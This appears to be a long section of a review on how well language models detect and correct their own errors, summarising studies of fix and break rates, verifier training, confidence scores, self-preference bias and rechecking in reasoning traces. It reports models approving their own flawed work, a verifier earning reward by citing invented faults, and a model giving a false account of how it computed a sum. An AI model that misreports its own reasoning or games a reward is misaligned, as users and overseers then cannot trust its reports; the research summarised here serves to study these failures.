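To correct a mistake, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find where, and produce something better. Tyen and colleagues tested finding errors separately from correcting them. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, models could correct errors once they were told where the errors were, which suggests that the difficulty lies in finding them. If so, a reader who points to a doubtful step helps the model much more than one who asks whether it is sure.

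Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, measuring separately how often they recognised their errors and how often they fixed them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27 percent when asked to verify and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10 percent but fixed 29 percent. A model can apparently solve a problem correctly on a second attempt without having noticed its first mistake. However, the recognition test included no correct solutions, so a model could have scored well by calling everything wrong.

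Li also gave the models a hint about the location of the error, based on the model's own guess. With the hint, GPT-3.5's fix rate fell from 27 to 15 percent and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29 to 13 percent. Li concludes that hints hurt all three models, although DeepSeek-Chat fixed more of its 30 errors with a hint (eight) than without (five). This is consistent with Tyen and colleagues' findings, since a hint that points to the wrong step may be worse than none.

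Li rechecked only wrong answers, so the experiment did not measure break rates, but the formula gives the highest break rate each model could have without losing accuracy. GPT-3.5 was right on 66 percent of the problems, and at its fix rate it could break up to about 14 percent of its right answers. DeepSeek-Chat was right on 94 percent and fixed 17 percent of its errors, so it would lose accuracy if it broke much more than 1 percent of its right answers.

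### Review in a fresh session

One possible reason models miss their own errors is that the conversation presents the faulty text as their own. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning traces and found that they often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from someone else. This happened with an average of 64.5 percent of errors, according to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026). An obvious remedy is to paste only the finished work into a new conversation.

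Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. The model found 27 percent of the errors when it reviewed in a fresh session and 28 percent when it reviewed in the original session. It raised fewer unfounded points in the fresh session, but the difference on a score combining both measures was small (28.6 against 27.1) and not statistically significant. A second review in the original session, with the first still in view, scored 21.7, clearly worse than a fresh review.

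The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for fresh sessions over a single ordinary review, but Song withdrew that claim after an audit. In one run, 92 percent of the reviewers' comments appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so the model may not have produced them. Song excluded the run but could not verify the other records from the same model. The results come from one author and have not been peer reviewed, so they are weak evidence for or against fresh sessions. In every type of session, the reviewers missed more than 70 percent of the planted errors, which would make "I reviewed this and found no problems" a weak assurance.

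*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same material that added reviewers from other developers. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 43 percent of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 57 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better as an outside reviewer than Claude Opus 4.6 was at reviewing its own work.

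### Training models to correct themselves

The experiments so far test models on something their developers may never have trained them to do. SCoRe (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, was an early attempt to teach self-correction through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Liu and colleagues, Kumar's group had found that ordinary models lose accuracy when they revise. Zhang cites the group's work as evidence that training can teach a model to verify and correct its answers.

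Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied why such training might help. They built tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, that did only multiplication or Sudoku. After each step, the model marked its work right or wrong, and it retried any step it marked wrong. For a simplified version with unlimited retries, they proved that checking improves accuracy as long as the check is better than chance, meaning that its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to less than 1.

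That condition is much easier to meet than the one for fix and break rates. Suppose a model gets a step right 80 percent of the time, and a poor check passes 90 percent of right steps and 60 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 720 right steps and 120 wrong ones pass, so 86 percent of the accepted steps are right. False alarms do little damage because the model tries again and will probably get the step right again. Retrying until a step passes fixes 34 percent of the steps that were wrong at first and breaks only 1.4 percent of those that were right. A model that changes its answer whenever it suspects an error lacks this protection.

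Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The models checked themselves more often and did better on problems like those in their training, but their checks did not become reliably more accurate. These models were tiny and used no natural language, so they differ greatly from commercial ones. Still, developers have trained large reasoning models with similar rewards, and the result is a reason not to assume that a model that rechecks often does so carefully.

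Training a model for long reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a further review will help. Zhang found that when Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open reasoning model, reviewed its GSM8K answers, it corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong. Its first answers were right 92 percent of the time, which left few to correct. About half of its first reasoning traces also hit the length limit, so the experiment did not test the model at its best.

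### Errors that rereading can catch

Rechecking probably fixes slips more often than misunderstandings, because a model that drops a carry once may well get it right the next time, while a misunderstanding is likely to persist. Li's results fit this. Calculation mistakes made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek-Chat's, and GPT-3.5 fixed a larger share of its errors than DeepSeek-Chat did. But the models classified their own errors, DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, and Li did not report fix rates for each kind of error. The difference between the two models' fix rates could easily be chance.

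The planted errors in Song's first experiment give a more direct comparison. Reviewers in both kinds of session found about half of the factual errors and more than a third of the internal contradictions. They found only about a fifth of the places where a needed function was missing, and even fewer of the places where the work ignored the setting where people would use it. Omissions are harder to notice on rereading because there is no faulty sentence to see. Song did not test these differences for significance, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

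The best evidence is for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A classic example is SAT, in which the solver has to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Finding a combination that works can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared SAT with BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The fix and break rates below are calculated from the paper's counts, and the last column shows the fix rate the model needed to break even.

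| Model | Test | First answers right | Fix rate | Break rate | Fix rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 76% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 11% | 12% | 77% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | SAT | 97% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, multiple choice | 84% | 25% | 3.5% | 18% |
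| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 34% | 16% | 27% | 14% |

On SAT, the two models fixed most or all of their errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The three other models in the study also made large gains there, and none lost more than about 6 percent of its right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points but abandoned about three quarters of the answers it had got right, which looks more like reshuffling answers than checking them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most capable model in the study but no longer a current one, gained about a point on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, too little to rule out chance. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning, leaving less for a later review to fix.

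The SAT results cover only one type of puzzle, and they can't by themselves rule out repaired formatting as the explanation, since that would also fix many answers and break none. The BBEH results offer some wider support. Two AI models rated how easy each BBEH task was to check, and models gained more from rechecking on tasks rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Rechecking generally brought little or no gain on tasks that scored low for both ease of checking and amount of reasoning, such as recommending a film.

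An explicit rule helps only if the model can apply it using information it has been given or reliably recalls. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed an obvious but wrong answer and a single right one, and the models were not to copy questions already used in such tests. Only 23 percent of their first attempts met the rules. The software then identified the failed items, and the models reflected on the failures and tried again, which raised the figure to 44 percent. Successful items were left unchanged, so this procedure, too, had a break rate of zero by design.

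Much of the improvement may have come from having another try, since asking for a replacement without reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent expected by chance from the overall mix of failures. For example, o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads spreading across a lake, wrongly reasoning that it was widely shared but not part of the test. After reflecting on the failure, it gave the same justification and proposed the puzzle again. AI models judged the items and agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact rates are uncertain.

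## Experiments that ask a model whether its answer is right

In some experiments, a model receives a question and a proposed answer, often its own, and judges whether the answer is correct without revising it. This is about as close as an experiment comes to "I checked, and it is correct," though the instructions ask for the verdict, as they do with the robot-control agents.

### Two ways a verdict can be wrong

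When a model judges its answers, its miss rate is the share of wrong answers it approves, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Overall accuracy does not show the two rates separately. If 80 percent of a model's answers are right and it approves every answer, 80 percent of its verdicts are right, but its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely to approve a right answer and a wrong one.

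In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both rates on very hard mathematics. They collected 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most requiring a proof or another open-ended answer, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier error, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. By this standard, 42 of the 200 solutions were correct.

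The researchers then asked 29 models to judge every step. The table shows four of these models, with the ratios and counts calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps approved | Likelihood ratio per step | Correct solutions approved | Flawed solutions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 4.4 | 36 of 42 | 10 of 158 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 4.1 | 34 of 42 | 15 of 158 |
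| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 1.7 | 41 of 42 | 65 of 158 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 1.1 | 41 of 42 | 126 of 158 |

The weaker judges erred by approving nearly every solution. A solution picked at random had a 21 percent chance of being correct. That chance rose to 78 percent if GPT-5 approved the solution, but only to 39 percent if Claude Sonnet 4 did. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact figures matter less now than the gap between good and bad judges.

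The results for whole solutions also somewhat overstate how well the judges found errors, because objecting to any step counted as rejecting the solution, even if the error was in a different step. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for the first faulty step, it named the right one in 63 percent of the flawed solutions.

### Reading confidence from the probability of "True"

Before a model writes "correct" or "incorrect," it computes a probability for each verdict. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) proposed using the probability that the model assigns to an answer being correct as a confidence score, which they called P(True). They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability of "(A)" as the next token.

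Ideally, such a score is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers with a score of 80 percent are right. When Kadavath and colleagues' models judged their own answers without examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50 percent. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, calibration was reasonably good. Answers that the largest model scored above 50 percent were right much more often than its answers overall. A chatbot user normally sees only the written verdict, which is the same whether the score is 51 percent or 99 percent.

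*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether P(True) improves on confidence signals that come from a model's first pass, without a separate self-check. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option whose words they assigned the highest probability. One first-pass signal is the average log-probability of an option's tokens, used so that long options aren't penalized for their length, and the other is the sum. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers hard school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions.

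The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score would give 0.5.

| Model | Test | Average log-probability | Total log-probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
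| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

P(True) did better than the average on the science questions for Qwen and Phi-2, but the average was barely better than chance there. The total is harder to beat. If Qwen2.5-7B answers only the half of the science questions on which it is most confident, it gets 12 percent wrong when P(True) is used to select them and 15 percent wrong when the total is used. If it answers 80 percent of them, the total does better, with 24 percent wrong against 27 percent for P(True). The two methods don't always score the same answers, because the total sometimes gives a different option the top score.

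On TruthfulQA, the total beat P(True) for Qwen as well, and TinyLlama tended to give its wrong answers higher P(True) scores than its right ones, so a high score was evidence that an answer was wrong. Phalod suggests, only as an interpretation, that a model may notice when its reasoning is shaky but not when a fluent answer is false. But the two tests also differ in other ways.

### Judging one's own work

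Models seem to be worse at judging their own answers than those of weaker models. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size sorted right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. They suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the line between what it would accept and reject.

Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern three years later. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three, with only 4 correct solutions out of 72. Claude Sonnet 4 missed most of the errors in the other two models' solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in the other models'. Favouritism alone therefore doesn't explain why Gemini missed so many of its own errors, because GPT-5 often missed errors in Gemini's solutions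 too.

The experiment doesn't establish why stronger models' errors are harder to spot. Perhaps a strong solver avoids the obvious mistakes, so those that remain look like sound mathematics. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model acting as judge, approved the step. It also approved a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a case.

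Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared how well models judged their own answers and those of other models on nine sets of questions. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which is how much an approval should raise a reader's confidence. On average, the gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the questions also approved a larger share of their own wrong answers.

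This may partly reflect how hard the remaining errors are, since a better solver's wrong answers come from harder questions. Like Stav and colleagues, Lu and colleagues suspect that recent models have already checked their work while solving the problem. They searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of outputs from the Qwen3 models but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases don't prove that the model really checked its work.

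Other researchers have tested directly whether models favour their own answers. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed that leading models could recognise their own output and preferred it, and that better recognition went with a stronger preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects to earlier measurements because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are better, and could correctly choose them every time against a much weaker rival. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing the score a model gives its own response with a separate reference judgement of that response's quality.

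Studies that control for quality still seem to disagree. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judge's preference for its own work disappeared when it didn't know whose work it was seeing, but its ratings shifted when the researchers labelled identical material as its own or as another's. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a preference without such labels when judges graded against a list of criteria. The preference was larger for long outputs and for those the judge recognised as its own.

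The two results are compatible if the bias depends on the judge knowing or guessing that the work is its own. The blind test removed the stylistic clues that would let the judge guess. An ordinary chat is closer to the labelled condition, because its format marks the earlier answer as the model's own. It is less clear that this makes a model miss more errors, since Song's reviewers found about as many planted errors in the original session as in a fresh one.

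### Training a model to judge

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This method can't be used for proofs, where the argument itself is the answer, and even in calculations it rewards correct results reached by faulty steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects self-assessment. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the paper's proof-writing model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws.

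To train the verifier, they had experts mark proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and rewarded the verifier for matching the marks. But a verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark while citing faults it had made up. They therefore trained another model to assess whether the reported faults were real and justified the mark, and included its assessment in the verifier's reward.

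The proof writer then had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. If it kept to the required format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |S − P|) × Q,

where P is the verifier's mark for the proof, S is the mark the writer gave itself, and Q, between 0 and 1, is the quality of its written assessment. A writer that calls a fatally flawed proof perfect earns nothing, but one that admits the flaw and describes it accurately earns 0.24. For a proof with minor errors, an accurate assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection at most 0.50. Only a proof that is sound, and that the writer correctly recognises as sound, earns the full 1.

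However, the reward depends on the verifier's assessment. If the verifier misses a flaw, the writer gets full marks for claiming the proof is perfect, so training could teach the writer to miss the same flaws. This problem also affects part of the evidence that the method worked. The final verifier scored the writer's proofs for 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it gave the proofs the writer rated highest much better scores than the writer's average proof. But the writer had been developed from a verifier, so the two may miss the same flaws.

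Expert marking is a more independent test. The model wrote and revised many proofs for each problem, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks of its own. Experts marked the best proofs and found that the model had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 Olympiad and 11 of the 12 in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Shao and colleagues report that its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and that for the other problems the model typically found real faults in its proofs. They don't say how often a flawed proof passed all 64.

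Repetition can help here because the checks vary. If each check has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, the flaw has about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving all 64. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the model can never detect. The rule also works only if false alarms are very rare. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the proof would pass all 64 only about half the time.

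A majority vote among checks is less useful, because an objection that appears in only a few of them is outvoted. Pandit and colleagues combined up to 16 quick verdicts from an open model, gpt-oss-20B, by majority vote and saw no meaningful improvement. Letting the model reason for longer before giving a single verdict helped considerably.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to judge solutions. They trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for correct answers and the other only for correct verdicts on its own answers. The verdict training used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that a model could not score well by approving everything. The table shows the percentage of another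 model's solutions that each version judged correctly.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training the two smaller models to solve problems improved their judgement little or not at all. The researchers treat this as a general asymmetry, but the 7-billion-parameter model's judgement improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. Training to judge had a more consistent effect on solving. Across six mathematics tests, the models trained only to judge averaged 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 percent correct, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 percent for those trained to solve. The largest model trained to judge used about a quarter as much text as its counterpart trained to solve.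 Judging accuracy of 62 to 70 percent is still modest, and it can't be turned into a likelihood ratio without separate miss and false-alarm rates.

### Missing information and invented information

A model may check that an answer follows from the figures it has without checking where the figures came from. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this by adding made-up premises to school word problems. Some supplied a usable number, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3," in a problem that mentioned no price. Others, such as a statement that Jones was born in Ohio, were no help in the calculation. Both versions then asked for the total in dollars.

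With the useless premise, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information, but with the invented price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. Across four models of 2 to 26 billion parameters, the share of responses saying the question couldn't be answered fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the premise was usable. For the largest model, with a premise about someone in the problem, the share fell from 91 to 79 percent.

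This isn't quite a failure to detect falsehood, because the problem didn't contradict the premises, it only failed to support them. Someone who says "given that" may be setting the terms of the question, and nothing in the main experiment told the models to reject such premises. A smaller experiment avoids this difficulty but covers only the 2-billion-parameter model. Madiraju either deleted a number from partly finished working or replaced it with a wrong one, which the model could have checked against the problem. When the change came late in the working, the model reached the right answer 98 percent of the time after a deletion but only 35 percent after a replacement. Overall, it flagged about a third of the wrong numbers.

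The pattern didn't hold when the models judged finished solutions. When asked whether the answer followed, they approved between 78 and 99 percent of solutions from which Madiraju had deleted a necessary step. This is partly defensible, since a judge may be able to infer the missing step. The largest model objected to 29 percent of solutions with an invented fact but only 5 percent of those with a deleted step, the reverse of what Madiraju had predicted. The smaller models objected to both kinds about equally often, and one approved nearly everything.

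The first experiments matter most to a reader when a model works from figures it has found or been given. The claim "I checked the calculation" can be true of the $42 even if the price is invented. Asking the model to list each figure and its source would draw attention to the price, but a general instruction to be suspicious may not work. When Madiraju told the smallest model to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 39 percent, and it correctly rejected fewer contradictory questions.

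### Agreement among several attempts

A reader can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, rather than ask it to judge its own answer. Each attempt should be in a separate conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, taking the most common answer from such attempts improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, while having it review its own answer did not.

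Like rechecking, comparing attempts catches slips better than misunderstandings, because attempts based on the same misreading of the question will produce the same wrong answer. The method also works only when answers are easy to compare, which rules out most essays and proofs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison between agreement and self-verdicts. They took majority votes over 32 attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter model and then added the model's verdicts on its own attempts. Before this small model was trained to judge answers, its verdicts added nothing useful to agreement. They changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points on three of the tests and lowered it by 3.6 points on the fourth. After the training, they raised accuracy by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two tests and made no difference on another. They also raised it by 3.4 points on the remaining test, but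 that is only one extra problem out of 30.

The two methods can also be combined. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model five of its own attempts at a question before asking whether one of them was true. Its confidence scores improved markedly for short answers, but less for code and worked solutions. Seeing the other attempts presumably lowered the model's scores for answers it would otherwise have rated as plausible.

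Asking different models should help more if they make different mistakes, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that they often make the same ones. They compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would mislead anyone, or from mistakes in the answer key.

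A second model's agreement is useful evidence that an answer is right, but less so when the two models tend to make the same errors. As a rough calculation, suppose each model is right 80 percent of the time, and the second is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong. If they pick wrong options at random, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 5 and raises the probability that the answer is right from 80 to 95 percent. If they pick the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the ratio is about 3 and the probability rises to only 92 percent.

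Shared errors can be far more common in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Including weaker models would have lowered the vote's score even without shared errors. But when most of the models that fail choose the same wrong option, a reader who consults several models may find most of them agreeing on a wrong answer.

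## Studies of the reasoning a model shows

A reader can use the working a model shows as an argument for its answer or as a record of how the model reached it. As an argument, the working supports the answer if its steps are right, and the reader can check those steps without knowing how the model came to write them. As a record, it is useful only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

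Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but Anthropic's researchers had found that it added them another way. Its account was a false record of what it did, yet anyone who follows the steps still has good reason to believe the answer, because carrying the 1 does give 95. A trace can also be an accurate record of a faulty calculation, as when a model adds 69,400 and 27,760 in its trace, gets 97,060 instead of 97,160, and uses that figure.

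A reader can check a sum by following the steps shown, even if the model didn't reach the answer that way. Whether the steps accurately record what the model did matters when the reader can't follow them, or when the claim is about the model's own conduct, such as "I solved this two ways and the results agreed" or "I worked this out without relying on your figure."

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find errors planted in reasoning about images. Missing premises were harder to spot than contradictions or invented details, much as Song's reviewers overlooked omissions more often than factual errors.

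### Rechecks that leave the answer unchanged

Reasoning models often reach an answer well before the end of the trace and then keep checking it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this extra checking achieves. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model read each trace line by line and listed every line that gave an answer to the question, without judging whether it was right. A program then compared each listed answer with the correct one. Human reviewers looked at 426 of the listed answers and accepted 94 percent.

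In over 90 percent of the rechecks, the model arrived again at the answer it already had. Rechecks that replaced a wrong answer with a right one usually made up less than 2 percent. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the total, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Models also recheck intermediate results before they have an answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* counts these rechecks too, and separates them from "rethinks," in which the model changes its approach. GPT-5 labelled the steps and judged that about 85 to 95 percent of rechecks confirmed the existing result. The researchers then built a system that looked up how similar rechecks had turned out and told the model to move on if they had rarely found an error. This shortened the output by up to 20 percent without lowering accuracy.

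In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied passages in which a model reaffirms what it has just written, usually after correct steps. When they restarted a model several times from the point where such a passage began, it sometimes rechecked its work and sometimes continued with the solution. Blocking the word "wait" wherever a model gave it a low probability shortened the output of five models by 8 to 19 percent and barely changed their accuracy. The classifier that identified these passages was right only 81 percent of the time, but the restarts suggest that chance partly determines whether "wait, let me double-check" appears in a trace.

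The number of rechecks is also a poor measure of how carefully a model worked. Kang and colleagues found more rechecks on easier problems. Magistral-Small, for example, averaged nine answers per trace on Math500, the easiest set, and four on the 2024 AIME, a hard American math competition.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, offer a partial explanation. They made three models answer questions immediately, 64 times each, to see what they would guess without reasoning. A model's output was 21 to 43 percent longer when its guesses were far from the answer it later reached by reasoning than when they were close. The guesses were often poor, with DeepSeek-R1 getting only 3 percent of the AIME answers right, so a conflict with a guess was weak evidence of a mistake.

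In a further test, the researchers deleted the question as soon as one model had reached its first answer. The model wrote 31 to 53 percent less after that point, and its accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. Without the question, the model could no longer check whether it had misread anything, so the rechecks it skipped would probably have caught few misreadings.

### How often a recheck catches an error

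These results don't show that rechecks are careless, because a recheck should confirm a right answer. If 90 percent of first answers are right, even a perfect check will confirm 90 percent of them. But Kang and colleagues' confirmatory category also includes failures, where the model repeated a wrong answer. A more useful figure is the fix rate within the trace, which is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects before the trace ends.

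The table shows the percentages of first and final answers that were right, as reported by Kang and colleagues. The figure in brackets is an estimate, based on those percentages, of the net share of wrong first answers that the model corrected. It is net because each right answer that became wrong cancels out one correction.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 to 82.1 (2%) | 72.7 to 80.3 (28%) | 92.2 to 97.4 (67%) |
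| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 to 78.5 (9%) | 67.7 to 73.5 (18%) | 90.9 to 93.9 (33%) |
| Magistral-Small | 83.8 to 84.2 (2%) | 68.9 to 77.5 (28%) | 94.0 to 97.0 (50%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6 to 90.0 (4%) | 78.4 to 82.6 (19%) | 95.2 to 98.4 (67%) |

So rechecking appears to repair many errors on easy problems and few on the hardest. But the figures for Math500 are doubtful, because fewer than one in ten first answers were wrong and the model that picked out the answers was wrong about 6 percent of the time. If that model listed an intermediate result as the first answer, the trace would appear to contain an error and a correction when it contained neither.

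Another experiment in the paper gives a second estimate for Qwen3-8B. When a small detector stopped the model's reasoning at its first answer, average accuracy across the five sets fell from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. This implies that further reasoning normally repairs about a fifth of the wrong first answers, which matches the average of the first estimate, calculated from the accuracies. The two methods agree less well on individual sets, such as AIME 2024, where the first gives 2 percent and the second gives 19 percent.

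If a model corrects a fifth of its wrong first answers and doesn't spoil any right ones, a right answer is about 1.25 times as likely as a wrong one to survive the rechecks. For Qwen3-8B, that likelihood ratio raises the probability that a surviving answer is right from 81 to about 84 percent. The true ratio is slightly higher, because the model sometimes replaces one wrong answer with another, but survival is still modest evidence that an answer is right.

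The experiments also suggest that more practice at rechecking doesn't make models much better at it. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on traces with different numbers of rechecks. Models trained on the most rechecks scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the fewest, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. In another test, they varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all. Whatever the share, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only 4 to 6 percent of the time. Training also affected other things more than the quality of the checks in Yu and colleagues' tiny models.

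Researchers can directly measure how often a model misses errors by planting them. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, started each trace with working that contained a wrong sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. They used Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error in 43 percent of school word problems from GSM8K and 82 percent of the harder problems from Math500. The R1 models did so in fewer than 6 percent of the GSM8K problems. If we ignore false alarms, when Qwen3-4B reports no error, the likelihood ratio in favour of the working being free of such an error is 1.7 on GSM8K and 5.5 on Math500. For the R1 models on GSM8K, it is at most about 1.06. Two models can therefore write equally long traces but differ greatly in how likely they are to catch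 a mistake in them.

Models may catch planted errors more easily than their own, because planted errors are someone else's slips on problems the model can usually solve. Phan and colleagues found that in ordinary runs, with nothing planted, a trace that ended in a wrong conclusion was followed by a right answer in only 0 to 11 percent of cases, depending on the model and test. (These percentages are calculated from their table, which gives shares of all runs.) These errors had already survived any rechecks in the trace, so they are the hard cases. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also separates made-up errors from those a model makes itself. As its title reports, training models on made-up errors failed to teach them to correct their mistakes.

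### Right answers with wrong steps

Phan and colleagues also found many right answers after faulty reasoning. On GSM8K, the R1 models gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of runs even though the planted error remained uncorrected in the trace. In one example, the error 3 + 4 = 6 led the 32-billion-parameter model to conclude in its trace that the amount was $20, but its final answer was the correct amount, $18.

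The model might have memorised the answer, so the researchers wrote new problems. It might also have ignored the trace and solved the problem again, so they hid the question or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above." The effect persisted in every case. They conclude that the models detect the error internally without mentioning it. However, the trace still contained most of the figures, so the tests don't quite rule out the simpler explanation that the model redid the sum while writing its answer.

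In either case, the trace gives the reader no reason to believe $18, because its argument leads to $20. Someone who reads both the trace and the answer will notice the conflict and can look for the mistake, but the answer alone gives no sign that anything went wrong.

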